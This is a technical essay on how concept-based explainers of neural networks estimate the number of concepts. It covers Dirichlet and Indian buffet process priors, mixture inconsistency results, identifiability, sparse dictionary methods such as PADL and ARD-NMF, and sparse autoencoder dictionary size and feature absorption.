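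The weights that predict the network's label from the concepts also need a prior that keeps them near zero, because each new concept adds 102 of them for the flower photographs. These weights also influence K, because the objective rewards splitting a concept whose two halves point to different predicted labels. The inferred number of concepts depends on the network's predictions as well as the geometry of its embeddings.

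In PACE's generative steps, each patch counts $J a_{mj}$ times, where $a_{mj}$ is its attention weight, so an image's patches count as $J = 197$ observations in total. The published updates omit the factor $J$, so the patches together count as one observation. With $\alpha_{\text{img}} = 1$, the prior would then influence an image's explanation as much as the image itself does. To avoid this, a user would have to restore the factor or choose a much smaller $\alpha_{\text{img}}$.

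With T = 200, the covariance matrices contain about 118 million numbers, twice as many as PACE has with K = 100, and each round of fitting takes roughly twice as long. After fitting, all 200 concepts have weights above zero, so the user needs a cut-off to report a K, such as counting only concepts whose expected number of patches is at least one.

The same change would be simpler for VALC, because it has no label or altered copy. Wang and colleagues designed VALC to learn concepts jointly at the dataset, document and word levels, which match those of the hierarchical process. According to Li, most applications of that process find topics in text using word counts rather than embeddings.

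Gibbs sampling would avoid the truncation level, but it is slow on this scale. Catalano and Del Sole point out that the usual sampler reassigns observations one at a time and each assignment depends on all the others, so it is hard to run in parallel and successive rounds resemble each other. They remove the tables by choosing a particular prior for the concentration parameter. The difficult part of their sampler then involves 2*k* + 1 numbers for *k* distinct values, however many observations there are. For 100 concepts that would be 201 numbers, although an explainer would still have to assign each patch to a concept.

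### Why the inferred number can be too high

Even if the embeddings came from a fixed number of Gaussians, a Dirichlet process mixture may not find that number, however much data it has. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, prove that it can fail even in the easiest case, where the data come from a single Gaussian with centre 0 and standard deviation 1. Their model has the correct standard deviation, draws possible centres from the same Gaussian and uses $\alpha$ = 1. As the number of points grows, the probability that the model assigns to there being only one cluster, the correct answer, falls to zero.

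The reason is that the prior gives more probability to uneven clusters. The prior probability that all *n* points are in one cluster is 1/*n*. A particular split into *k* and *n* − *k* points has probability (*k* − 1)!(*n* − *k* − 1)!/*n*!. Multiplying by the number of ways to choose the *k* points gives 1/(*k*(*n* − *k*)). For large *n*, splitting off one point is therefore about as probable as not splitting, splitting off two is about half as probable, and splitting off three is about a third as probable.

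The data do little to prevent this, because in a large sample, moving one point into its own cluster worsens the fit by a factor of at most about √2. Miller and Harrison show that, even counting only these single-point splits, and counting them conservatively, the probability of one cluster cannot exceed about 74% in the limit. Larger splits add 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a sum that grows without limit and drives the probability to zero. The sum grows slowly (its first thousand terms, starting from 1, add up to about 7.5), so the proof does not imply that the error is severe in a dataset of ordinary size.

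Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, extend the result to Gaussians in several dimensions, to many other distributions and to a wider family of processes. For this general case, they prove only that the probability of the true number of components does not approach 1. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) separates the proof into a condition on how the prior divides points into groups and a condition on how the data fit a single cluster. In Miller and Harrison's simulation with four Gaussians, a typical result had four large clusters and two tiny ones.

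They do not consider this a defect of Dirichlet processes, which estimate the overall distribution of the data very well. They object to using the processes to count groups. Geneticists had done this to find out how many populations a species has, in one case using samples from 216 impalas. Officials may rely on such numbers for conservation.

### Replies to the counting problem

Tiny extra clusters in an explainer add work for a reader who inspects every concept, even though a concept with five patches out of 1.4 million barely changes any image's proportions. Deleting small clusters saves that work but could remove a rare concept that matters for a few images. Miller and Harrison add that such deletion abandons the model, and that it is unclear which model, if any, would justify it.

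*Analysis of the maximal posterior partition in the Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture* (2016) points out that the result concerns the number of clusters, not the grouping itself. Users who care mainly about which patches belong together could take the single most probable grouping. Under the paper's conditions, this grouping needs only a limited number of clusters to cover any bounded region, even as data accumulate. A stable grouping with a few stray patches may be good enough for identifying concepts.

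Miller and Harrison's proofs also keep $\alpha$ fixed. They conjectured that giving it a prior might not help. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022) proves that, for certain finite mixtures, a suitable prior on $\alpha$ makes the inferred number of components converge to the true number. Since software such as the package by Ross and colleagues samples $\alpha$ by default, Miller and Harrison's result may not apply to many analyses.

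Miller and Harrison recommend a prior on K, the number of concepts. The model draws a finite K from a distribution that gives every positive whole number some probability, then draws K proportions and K concepts. Under very general conditions, the model recovers the true number if the data come from a finite mixture of the assumed kind. They report that the sampling algorithm is nearly identical to the one for a Dirichlet process, so computation is no reason to avoid this prior. A version of PACE could use it, and it seems the better choice if one believes the network has a definite number of concepts.

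### When concepts are not Gaussian

All these guarantees require the assumed shape of a cluster to be correct. Miller and Harrison warn that the shape is wrong in most applications, and that estimates of the number of clusters are then likely to suffer severely. In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2021) proved a result of this kind for models with a prior on a finite K. If the assumed shape is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular number of clusters goes to zero as data accumulate, and the inferred number grows without limit.

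In outline, suppose that "striped texture" forms a curved band in embedding space. Adding Gaussians improves the fit, but no finite number matches the band exactly. Each additional Gaussian improves the average log-likelihood per point by some small amount $\delta$, so the total gain over $n$ points is $n\delta$. The penalty for its *p* additional parameters is about $(p/2)\log n$, which grows much more slowly with $n$. With enough points, the gain from another Gaussian always exceeds the penalty.

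For one-dimensional data, a new Gaussian has three parameters: a centre, a spread and a weight. If $\delta$ is 0.001, the gain with 1,000 points is 1 and the penalty is about 10, so the model does not add the Gaussian. With 100,000 points from the same distribution, the gain is 100 and the penalty is about 17, so the model adds it.

In PACE, a Gaussian has about 296,000 parameters, so the penalty is far larger. If each of the 1.4 million flower patches counts as one observation, the same approximation implies that a new concept would have to raise the average log-likelihood by about 1.5 per patch. With ten times as many images, an increase of 0.17 would be enough. At practical sample sizes, the inferred number could therefore be too low or too high. Concepts with the same spread in every direction have only about 770 parameters each, so the penalty for adding one is far smaller. They also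 fit elongated clusters badly, which would push the number up.

Neither a prior on $\alpha$ nor a prior on K solves this problem. More flexible shapes would reduce $\delta$ and delay the growth, but no standard distribution is likely to match a network's embeddings exactly.

One can instead treat the inferred K as a level of detail, meaning the number of Gaussians worth using for these embeddings, given this H, this shape and this number of images. K's growth with the number of images is then no longer an error, because more images allow a finer description, just as a larger sample allows a histogram with narrower bars. But under this interpretation, a K of 140 would not mean that the network has 140 concepts, and it would be comparable with another network's K only if the images and settings were the same.

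The objection also assumes that a true finite number of concepts exists. If further photographs keep bringing in new species and backgrounds, there may be no such number, and the inferred number should grow with the data. Miller and Harrison accept using a Dirichlet process in that case, provided it describes the source of the data well.

### What identifiability proofs assume about the number

A method is identifiable if it provably recovers the true concepts under stated assumptions. These proofs generally assume the true number of concepts is known, so they don't provide a way to establish it.

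*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) studies concepts that are directions in a network's embedding space. Its motivating example is a traffic light at night that a network misclassified as a jack-o'-lantern, apparently because most jack-o'-lanterns in its training pictures had dark backgrounds. An explanation that mixes darkness with other features would hide this mistake.

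Leemann and colleagues assume that K true components *z*, such as wingspan and beak length, determine each image, and that the embedding is *e* = *Dz*, where D is an invertible K × K matrix. The method must find a matrix M for which *Me* equals *z*, up to the order and scale of the entries. Principal component analysis achieves this if the components are uncorrelated, have different variances and lie at right angles in the embedding space. Independent component analysis allows other angles but needs independent components, at most one of which may be Gaussian. They add two methods for dependent components, which rely on each component affecting the pixels differently.

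Because D is square, the number of components, K, has to equal the length of the embedding, which would be 768 for the vision transformer that PACE explains. If the true K were 100, a user would first have to reduce the embeddings to 100 dimensions without losing any component, which requires knowing K. The theorems therefore guarantee that a method finds the right directions when K is correct, but they don't provide a way to find K.

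Zheng and colleagues do not assume linearity, but they also fix the number of concepts, *n*. Some of the *n* concept variables depend on the class, and others, such as lighting, do not. They prove that comparing two classes can separate the concepts unique to each. For example, comparing sharks with turtles would separate "predator" and "sleek body" from "shell", even though both classes share "ocean". The guarantee can hold for some concepts even when the data are not varied enough for the rest, so a user could trust part of an explanation without having the complete list.

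Their assumptions imply that one could, in principle, estimate *n* from the data. An observation is a smooth, invertible function of the *n* variables, so the possible observations form an *n*-dimensional surface. No model with a different number of continuous variables could produce the same surface under the same assumptions. Noise in real images would blur the surface, however.

Even a perfect estimate of *n* would not determine K for PACE, because the two numbers count different things. Zheng and colleagues would treat wing length as one variable, and Leemann and colleagues would treat it as one direction. In a Gaussian mixture, the embeddings of short, medium and long wings might form three clusters, which would count as three concepts. Like HDBSCAN, a mixture may also need a separate cluster for "long brown wing", whereas the other two approaches would combine a length with a colour.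 The Indian buffet process, a relative of the Dirichlet process, lets one patch have several concepts.

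## Starting with many concepts and switching off those not needed

An explainer can also infer K, the number of concepts, by starting with more concepts than it should need and removing some during fitting. It either learns from the data which concepts to switch off, or penalises each concept so that it stays only if it improves the fit enough. The user then counts the concepts that remain. In *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2022) present this as a general strategy of giving a model too many parameters and using a prior that favours zeros to determine how many remain.

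Some of these methods switch a concept off for the whole dataset, which lowers K. Others switch it off only for individual inputs, which makes the explanation sparser but leaves K unchanged.

### The Indian buffet process

The Dirichlet process assigns each patch to one concept. The Indian buffet process makes a separate yes-or-no choice for every concept, so a patch showing grass and a paw can have both. Ten motifs that occur in any combination then need ten concepts instead of 1,023 clusters, one for each combination. *The Indian Buffet Process* (Griffiths and Ghahramani, 2011) defines the process as a distribution over tables of zeros and ones with a fixed number of rows and an unlimited number of columns. Here each row is a patch and each column is a concept.

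A version with a finite K comes first. For each concept *k*, draw a probability $b_k$, then use it to switch the concept on or off in each patch *i*:

$$b_k \sim \text{Beta}\left(\frac{\alpha}{K},1\right),\qquad z_{ik}\sim\text{Bernoulli}(b_k)$$

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Network Sparsification with Dependent Variational Beta-Bernoulli Dropout*, describe each observation as a function of the sum of the vectors whose switches are on. In the simplest case, the embedding of a patch is the sum of its concepts plus noise.

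The average of $b_k$ is α/(K + α), so a patch has Kα/(K + α) concepts on average. With α = 5, that is 4 concepts if K = 20 and 4.95 if K = 500. As K grows without limit, the average number of concepts per patch approaches α. Most columns are then empty, and only concepts with at least one patch count.

In the restaurant version of this limit, the first customer takes a random number of dishes, α on average. Customer *i* takes each earlier dish with probability *m*/*i*, where *m* is the number of people who have already taken it, and then tries α/*i* new dishes on average. With α = 5, the first patch has about 5 concepts, the second adds 2.5 and the third adds 1.7. The expected total for N patches is therefore

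$$\mathbb{E}[K]=\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{i}$$

| Patches | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 26 | 52 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 49 | 98 |
| 1,412,293 (flowers) | 14.7 | 74 | 147 |

The total number of concepts follows a Poisson distribution, as *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs* (2012) points out, so 100 patches with α = 5 would usually have between 21 and 31 concepts before the embeddings are taken into account. A finite K gives fewer. With the same α and number of patches, about 14 concepts would appear at least once if K = 20, 23 if K = 100, and 25.6 if K = 1,000.

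The column for α = 1 matches the Dirichlet process. In the buffet process, α also sets the average number of concepts per patch. Someone who expects 100 concepts in the flower photographs would need α = 6.8, which also assumes that each small patch shows nearly seven concepts on average. Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich describe a version with a second parameter, so that the total number of concepts and the average per patch can be set separately. This version would suit an explainer better.

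Teh, Görür and Ghahramani, in *Stick-breaking Construction for the Indian Buffet Process*, derive another form of the process, which lists the concepts from the most to the least common:

$$b_k=\prod_{j=1}^{k}v_j,\qquad v_j\sim\text{Beta}(\alpha,1)$$

Each $v_j$ is the fraction of the stick that remains after a break. With α = 5 it averages 5/6, so the expected probabilities are 0.83, 0.69, 0.58 and so on, which add up to 5. In a Dirichlet process, the pieces of the stick add up to 1 because each patch is assigned only one concept. *Big Learning with Bayesian Methods* (2014) notes that the buffet process has no such restriction.

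In practice, software cuts the list off at a truncation level T, as *Spatially Dependent Indian Buffet Processes* (2024) does. Beyond T, each patch has $\alpha(\alpha/(1+\alpha))^T$ concepts on average. For α = 5 and 100 patches, T = 50 would omit about 0.05 active switches in total. The flower patches would need T = 112 to bring the expected number omitted below 0.01.

These numbers come from the prior. During fitting, an algorithm evaluates each switch by comparing how well the patch's embedding fits with the concept on and with it off. A concept disappears once it is switched off for every patch. Concepts can also be added, so the untruncated process is fully non-parametric. But like a Gaussian mixture, it will probably keep adding concepts as data accumulate if the concepts' assumed shape is slightly wrong.

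### An early use on documents

El-Arini, Fox and Guestrin (2012), in *Concept Modeling with Superwords*, used the buffet process to find concepts in collections of text. Each concept is a small set of words that serve the same purpose, so the concepts describe documents rather than a neural network. The model first selects a document's concepts and then, for each concept, the words that appear in the document. A Republican's speeches can therefore use "Obamacare" and a Democrat's "healthcare reform" for the same concept.

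The fitting algorithm changes the number of concepts as it runs. For each document, it proposes either creating a concept that only this document has or deleting an existing one. It accepts or rejects the proposal based on the prior and the fit to the text.

El-Arini and colleagues found that the text alone hardly determines how many concepts there are, because many concepts with few words each can fit it about as well as a few concepts with many words. They call this weak identifiability and show it on 100 artificial documents built from five concepts. The algorithm failed to recover one of the five, but recovered them all once the researchers added information about which words have similar meanings.

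The same choice would arise in explaining embeddings, where "bird" could be one concept or "beak", "wing" and "feather" could be three. El-Arini and colleagues made this choice using outside information, which amounts to specifying the level of detail the user wants.

They then analysed the speeches of 100 members of the US Congress during the health care debate. Thirty-four people saw ten pairs of word clouds, each with one cloud from the new model and one from a hierarchical Dirichlet process, and chose the more coherent cloud in each pair. On average, they chose the new model's cloud in 5.74 of the ten pairs. Sixteen people chose the new model more often, 6 chose the older one more often, and 12 chose each five times. The paper reports that 73% of participants preferred the new model's concepts, but this figure leaves out those 12.

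### Switches that choose from a given list

A concept bottleneck model can learn to set such switches for each image. Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a written list of concepts and compute the similarity $s_{nk}$ between image *n* and concept *k* with the image-and-text model CLIP. A separate layer with weights $w_k$ looks at the image's embedding $e_n$ and decides whether the concept should count:

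$$P(z_{nk}=1)=\text{sigmoid}(w_k^{T}e_n),\qquad \text{score}_{nc}=\sum_k V_{ck}\,z_{nk}\,s_{nk}$$

The weight of concept *k* for class *c* is $V_{ck}$. A prior with a constant probability of "on" discourages the model from switching on every concept. In the standard objective of this kind, if the prior probability is 1% and the model raises a concept's probability to 90% for one image, the penalty is 3.8 units of log-probability. Using the concept improves the objective only if it improves the prediction for that image by more than this. After training, a concept counts as active if its probability exceeds 5%.

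The full model has two levels. The upper level compares the whole image with a list of class names, and the active names decide which attributes the lower level may look for in 16 patches of the image. An earlier model by the same group, CDM, has switches on only one level. The table compares the upper level of the new model with CDM on the same lists:

| Photographs | Concepts in the list | CDM: accuracy | CDM: active per image | Two levels: accuracy | Two levels: active per image |
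|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 78.90% | 38 | 79.50% | 100 |
| Scenes | 717 | 64.55% | 93 | 64.00% | 341 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 76.55% | 140 | 77.40% | 272 |

The switches make explanations shorter with little loss of accuracy. Without switches, CDM reached 80.30% on birds and 66.25% on scenes, and on ImageNet it was slightly less accurate than with them. But K stays at 200, 717 or 1,000, because the model selects from the list for each image and cannot add a concept that is missing from it. A concept that is off for one albatross may be on for the next, so the number of active concepts per image gives no estimate of K. One could count the concepts that are on for at least one image, but this would include any concept that passed the 5% mark just once in thousands of images.

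The number of active switches is also a poor guide to what is in the picture. Linking the two levels raised the number for birds from 38 to 100 but changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. Panousis and colleagues suggest that the upper level needs more active names to give the lower level access to the right attributes.

They also compared the lower level's active attributes with those people had marked in each bird photograph. Of all the attributes that were active or marked, 17.6% were both. That is better than CDM's 9.5% on the same attributes, but most of the disagreement remains.

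### A price for each dictionary element

Other methods apply the price to the whole dataset. Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, analyse a method, PADL, that rebuilds data from a dictionary while limiting how many of its elements are ever used. Its objective is

$$\min_{D,R}\ \sum_{i}\|x_i-Dr_i\|^2+\lambda_1\sum_{i,k}R_{ki}+\lambda_2\sum_{k}\max_i R_{ki}$$

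Here $x_i$ is one input and each column of D is a dictionary element. The list $r_i$ contains the strength $R_{ki}$, between 0 and 1, of each element *k* in input *i*. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up all the strengths, so it favours few active elements per input (sparsity). The third adds up each element's highest strength anywhere in the data, so it favours few elements overall (parsimony).

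Suppose a stripe pattern has a strength of 0.5 in each of four patches. If a single element represents it, the strengths sum to 2 and their maximum is 0.5. If two near-copies represent it in two patches each, the strengths still sum to 2, but the two maxima add up to 1. The second term is the same for both solutions, while the third is lower for the single element. Once an element has a strength of 0.5 in one patch, the third term does not increase if the element also appears in other patches at strengths up to 0.5.

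This protection is incomplete. Two identical elements could each have a strength of 0.25 in all four patches. Their maxima would then add up to 0.5, the same as for the single element, so replacing the two with one would not lower the penalty.

Zhao and colleagues derive a condition under which removing an element pays. Let η be the largest match, in any input, between the element and what the other elements leave unexplained. Removal raises the squared error by at most 2η times the element's summed strengths, and it saves both penalties. It therefore lowers the objective if

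$$\lambda_1+\lambda_2\,\frac{\max_i R_{ki}}{\sum_i R_{ki}}>2\eta$$

Their estimated weights for small photographs were $\lambda_1$ = 1.31 and $\lambda_2$ = 1. An element with a strength of 0.5 in a single patch has a ratio of 1, so it is certain to be switched off if η is below 1.16. If it has that strength in 100 patches, the ratio is 0.01, and η has to be below 0.66 for the element to be certain to be switched off.

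Rare elements are thus easier to remove. Zhao and colleagues consider this desirable because an element that appears once is probably noise. But an explainer could then lose a pattern that appears in only a handful of images and may be what an auditor is looking for, such as a watermark that a classifier has learned to rely on.

To test the method, they cut greyscale versions of small photographs from the CIFAR-100 collection into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and started with 128 elements. An element counted as active if its highest strength on the test patches exceeded a threshold, which the method computes from the data after a warm-up phase. The table shows the results after training on 2,000 patches:

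| Method | Active elements | Reconstruction error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-SVD | 20 | 0.152 | 661 s |
| CRsAE | 56 | 0.106 | 32 s |
| JumpReLU sparse autoencoder | 61 | 0.104 | 3 s |
| PADL | 19 | 0.099 | 44 s |

PADL needed about a third as many elements as the sparse autoencoder. The difference in error is small compared with the variation between runs. Without the third term, PADL's error rose to 0.112, so the limit on elements did not reduce accuracy here. An earlier dictionary method based on the Indian buffet process had an error of 0.119 on the same photographs.

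These elements describe pixels, but Zhao and colleagues also used PADL to compress the image embeddings inside LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. Accuracy on one set of questions fell from 78.5% to 76.9%, so the elements kept most of the information needed to answer them. The experiments did not test whether people could recognise what an element stands for.

### Automatic relevance determination in a CRAFT-like explainer

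In the factorisation A ≈ UW that ICE and CRAFT use, concept *k* consists of a column $u_k$ of U (its strengths) and a row $w_k$ of W (its vector). Tan and Févotte (2011), in *Automatic Relevance Determination in Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with the β-Divergence*, add a way to remove concepts from this kind of factorisation. They give $u_k$ and $w_k$ a shared scale, $\lambda_k$, so that both shrink to zero together. For squared error, one of their two versions minimises

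$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|A-UW\|_F^2+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\frac{\|u_k\|_1+\|w_k\|_1+b}{\lambda_k}+c\log\lambda_k\right],\qquad c=n+p+a+1$$

*A* has *n* rows and *p* columns, $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise in each entry, and *a* and *b* are settings of the prior on the scales. The notation $\|u_k\|_1$ means the sum of the entries of $u_k$.

Tan and Févotte did not apply this to a network's activations. For CRAFT, it would replace the factorisation step as follows:

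1. Compute the embeddings of the image crops for one class and stack them into A, as CRAFT does now.
2. Start with more concepts than the class should need, such as 50 instead of CRAFT's 25.
3. Choose *a* and $\sigma^2$, and compute *b* from the average activation $\mu$ with $b=\sqrt{(a-1)(a-2)\mu/K}$, where K is the starting number.
4. Repeat these three updates until the scales stop changing:

$$u_{ik}\leftarrow u_{ik}\frac{(AW^T)_{ik}}{(UWW^T)_{ik}+\sigma^2/\lambda_k},\quad w_{kj}\leftarrow w_{kj}\frac{(U^TA)_{kj}}{(U^TUW)_{kj}+\sigma^2/\lambda_k},\quad \lambda_k\leftarrow\frac{\|u_k\|_1+\|w_k\|_1+b}{c}$$

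5. Count the concepts for which $(\|u_k\|_1+\|w_k\|_1)/b$ exceeds a tiny threshold, and delete the rest.
6. Run the procedure from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest objective.

The rest of CRAFT, including the importance scores and the example crops, would stay the same.

The updates remove weak concepts through feedback. When a concept's entries shrink, $\lambda_k$ shrinks too, which increases $\sigma^2/\lambda_k$ and makes the next update shrink the entries further. A concept that explains a lot of the data has a large $\lambda_k$, so the penalty barely affects it. With the best $\lambda_k$ substituted into the objective, the penalty for keeping concept $k$ is $c\log(1+(\|u_k\|_1+\|w_k\|_1)/b)$.

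For example, with 10,000 crops, 2,048 activations per crop, an average activation of 0.5, *a* = 5 and a starting K of 50, *b* is 0.35 and *c* is 12,054. A concept whose entries sum to 350 adds a penalty of about 83,400, so to be kept it must reduce the squared error by at least 167,000$\sigma^2$. That is 0.8% of the total squared error that noise with variance $\sigma^2$ would produce.

Because *c* contains *n*, the penalty for a concept grows roughly in proportion to the number of crops, whereas in a Gaussian mixture it grows only with the logarithm of that number. Each additional concept adds a coefficient for every crop, so a larger sample does not by itself favour a larger K. But the penalty for a concept present in only a few crops still counts all of them, so rare patterns risk being switched off here too.

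Tan and Févotte tested the method on data with a known number of components. They built artificial data from 5 components and started the factorisation with 10, and the version above found 5 over a wide range of *a*. They also used 256 noisy drawings of a swimmer with four limbs. Each limb is in one of four positions, giving 16 parts, and the same version found all 16 when it started with 32 components.

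In a test closer to real use, the researchers started with 18 components for a 15-second piano recording of four notes. The method kept six, one for each note, one for the hammers striking the strings and one for the release of the pedal. The sixth component was about 2,000 times as relevant as the seventh, so the exact threshold for counting a component did not matter. The best of ten runs always gave this result, but some individual runs did not. An ordinary factorisation with 18 components split one of the notes in two.

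### What still influences the count

In all these methods, the user no longer sets K but sets something else. For PADL, Zhao and colleagues measured how the starting size of the dictionary affects the outcome, with ten runs for each size:

| Starting size | Active elements | Share active | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 13 | 41% | 0.1013 |
| 64 | 14 | 22% | 0.0997 |
| 128 | 19 | 15% | 0.0994 |
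| 256 | 21 | 8% | 0.1002 |
| 512 | 24 | 5% | 0.1030 |

They describe the method as robust, which is true for compressing images. A starting size 16 times as large leaves only 85% more elements, so a poor guess of the starting size matters much less than a poor guess of K would. But someone who wants to know how many patterns the patches contain gets 13 or 24 depending on the starting size, which has no meaning of its own. The reconstruction error can't show which number is right, because it differs less between the rows than between repeated runs.

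The theory behind PADL doesn't explain these counts either. Zhao and colleagues derive the expected number of active elements by assuming that the strengths are independent random draws, and in their formula this number is proportional to the starting size. With their estimated distribution and 2,000 patches, practically all 128 elements would be active at any threshold below 0.9. They treat the assumption as an approximation for setting the penalties, so the low counts must come from the fitting.

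The form of the penalty also affects how many elements stay active. With a common alternative that penalizes each element by the square root of its summed squared strengths, 23% stayed active instead of 15%. The threshold can affect performance too. In the test with LLaVA-1.5, thresholds of 0.38, 0.42 and 0.46 gave accuracies of 71.5%, 77.0% and 76.7%. The computed value, 0.412, was close to the best of these, which is good evidence for the formula that sets it. However, any of these thresholds would exclude both of the identical stripe elements with strengths of 0.25, so the pattern would be missing from the total.

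The number of components that automatic relevance determination keeps depends on *a* and on which of its two versions the user picks. On the swimmer drawings, the version described above found 16 parts for every *a* from 5 to 500. The other version, which penalises squared entries, gave less consistent counts. When *a* was 750 or more, it kept all 32 components, including 16 extra ones that mostly described noise.

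The dependence on *a* was stronger with real data of unknown structure. Tan and Févotte factorised the share prices of 30 companies, starting with 25 components, and the number kept generally rose with *a*. They hid half of the prices and measured how well each factorisation predicted them. The factorisation that kept nearly all its components predicted them best. A user who wanted an accurate description of the prices would therefore have chosen a K close to 25, but could have used five components for a shorter description with a somewhat larger error.

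The starting number of concepts affects this method through *b*. Doubling it from 50 to 100 in the CRAFT example would raise the penalty for the same concept by only 5%. But in the three tests with a known answer, Tan and Févotte started with only two or three times the right number, so those tests don't show whether the method would still find five concepts if it started with 100.

The noise level $\sigma^2$ would probably cause more trouble in an explainer. Tan and Févotte assume that the user knows it or can estimate it, which is reasonable for a physical measurement. But a network's activations contain no measurement noise, so whatever the concepts fail to reproduce is part of what the network computed. The user therefore sets $\sigma^2$ by deciding how much of that to ignore. Doubling $\sigma^2$ doubles the reduction in error that each concept has to achieve.

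When Panousis and colleagues increased the number of patches per bird photograph from 4 to 256, the share of the 312 attributes that their learned switches left active fell from 35% to 25% (from about 110 to 78), and accuracy hardly changed. Thresholds below 5% made no significant difference to their results, and higher ones left fewer concepts active.

All the methods except the untruncated buffet process also have a hard upper limit on the number of concepts, because they can only remove them. PADL keeps its dictionary the same size during training, and users delete the inactive elements afterwards, as they might delete latents that never activate from a sparse autoencoder. If nearly all the starting concepts are in use, the user should start again with more, as with a truncation level.

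PADL and automatic relevance determination both choose which concepts to keep by how much of the activations each one reconstructs, without considering the explained model's predictions. They could therefore remove a faint pattern that determines the predicted class and keep a strong one that has no effect on it. A user can check for this by reconstructing the activations with and without the removed concepts and comparing the network's predictions.

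## Sparse autoencoders and the size of their dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders are popular explainers for language models, and their users choose the dictionary size, D, before training. Each latent (an element of the dictionary) is a candidate concept, so D has the same role as K in other explainers, though it is usually much larger than the values of K discussed so far.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

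A sparse autoencoder computes D latent activations from an embedding *x* of *n* numbers, then rebuilds the embedding from them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two steps as

$$f(x)=\sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x+b^{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W^{\text{dec}}f(x)+b^{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b*. The function σ turns most activations into zeros and leaves none negative. Each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent, so apart from the offset, the rebuilt embedding $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of a few directions. The training objective is

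$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. S in the second term is often the sum of the activations, and a larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer latents. TopK versions drop this penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations for each input. JumpReLU versions learn a threshold for each latent and set activations below it to zero. L0 is the average number of latents active per input. For language models, each input is a token (a word or part of a word).

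The dictionary size D usually exceeds the embedding length *n*, because researchers suspect that language models represent more features than their embeddings have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and nobody knows how many there are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this unknown number from both D and *n*. Training dictionaries of several sizes varies only D, so it does not measure the number of features.

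That number cannot be read from the reconstruction error either. Shi and colleagues cite a fit to dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2 9B, where the unexplained share of the variance with $D$ latents is $0.186+2.708\,D^{-0.317}$. This gives about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. The curve falls smoothly, without a bend at any particular $D$, and levels off above zero, though the final level is an extrapolation.

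### Sizes in use and latents that never fire

Dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents are common in 2026. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained both sizes for the language model Qwen3-1.7B. Other papers set D to a multiple of the embedding length, such as 8 or 16. The largest dictionaries have millions of latents.

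Some latents in a dictionary fire rarely or never. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) trained dictionaries of 2,048 latents on a one-layer language model, using a loss term that revives inactive latents. Across a million tokens, only 0.7% of the latents never fired, but 75% fired less than a tenth as often as they would have if all latents fired equally. In a variant with 8,192 latents, trained without the reviving term on another small model, 82% of the latents were dead, leaving 1,474 live.

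The share of dead latents therefore depends heavily on how the dictionary was trained. We also cannot infer the share in a dictionary of millions of latents from these small dictionaries. Counting only the live latents does not estimate how many features the model has, because live latents can split or mix features.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

When the dictionary size D increases, several narrower latents often replace a general one. Leask and colleagues give the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

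The sparsity penalty also encourages latents for combinations of concepts. With three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe every coloured shape, but two have to be active at once. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so the penalty favours them even though they add no information.

Splitting can occur even when the data has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on points from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. For every penalty weight up to about 7, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower sum of error and penalty than the best dictionary with two latents, so choosing D by this objective would have meant choosing 1,000 over 2.

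**Absorption** occurs when a general latent stops firing on inputs where a more specific latent fires instead. Shi and colleagues give a derivation based on work by Chanin and colleagues. Suppose one feature is "starts with S" and another is "the word *short*", so the second occurs only with the first. Their directions, $w_1$ and $w_2$, are perpendicular and have length 1. The embedding is then 0, $w_1$ or $w_1+w_2$.

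With one latent per feature, both latents fire on "short". Now let the specific latent's direction change to $w_2+\delta w_1$, while the general latent fires on "short" only with strength 1 − δ. The reconstruction stays perfect for any δ between 0 and 1. If $p_{10}$ is the probability of the first feature alone and $p_{11}$ that of both together, the expected sum of activations is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}$$

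This is lowest at δ = 1, where the general latent does not activate on "short". D equals the number of features in this example, so choosing the correct D would not prevent absorption.

Chanin and colleagues found such a case in the language model Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words starting with S did not fire on "short", but a latent specific to that word did. Removing the specific latent lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6 units, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Across many dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 35% and increased with D and sparsity. These figures cover only first-letter spelling and depend on three hand-set thresholds.

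Readers cannot see absorption in the examples on which a latent fires. For instance, every example for a "starts with S" latent does start with S. To find absorption, readers would have to check whether any words on which the latent does not fire also start with S.

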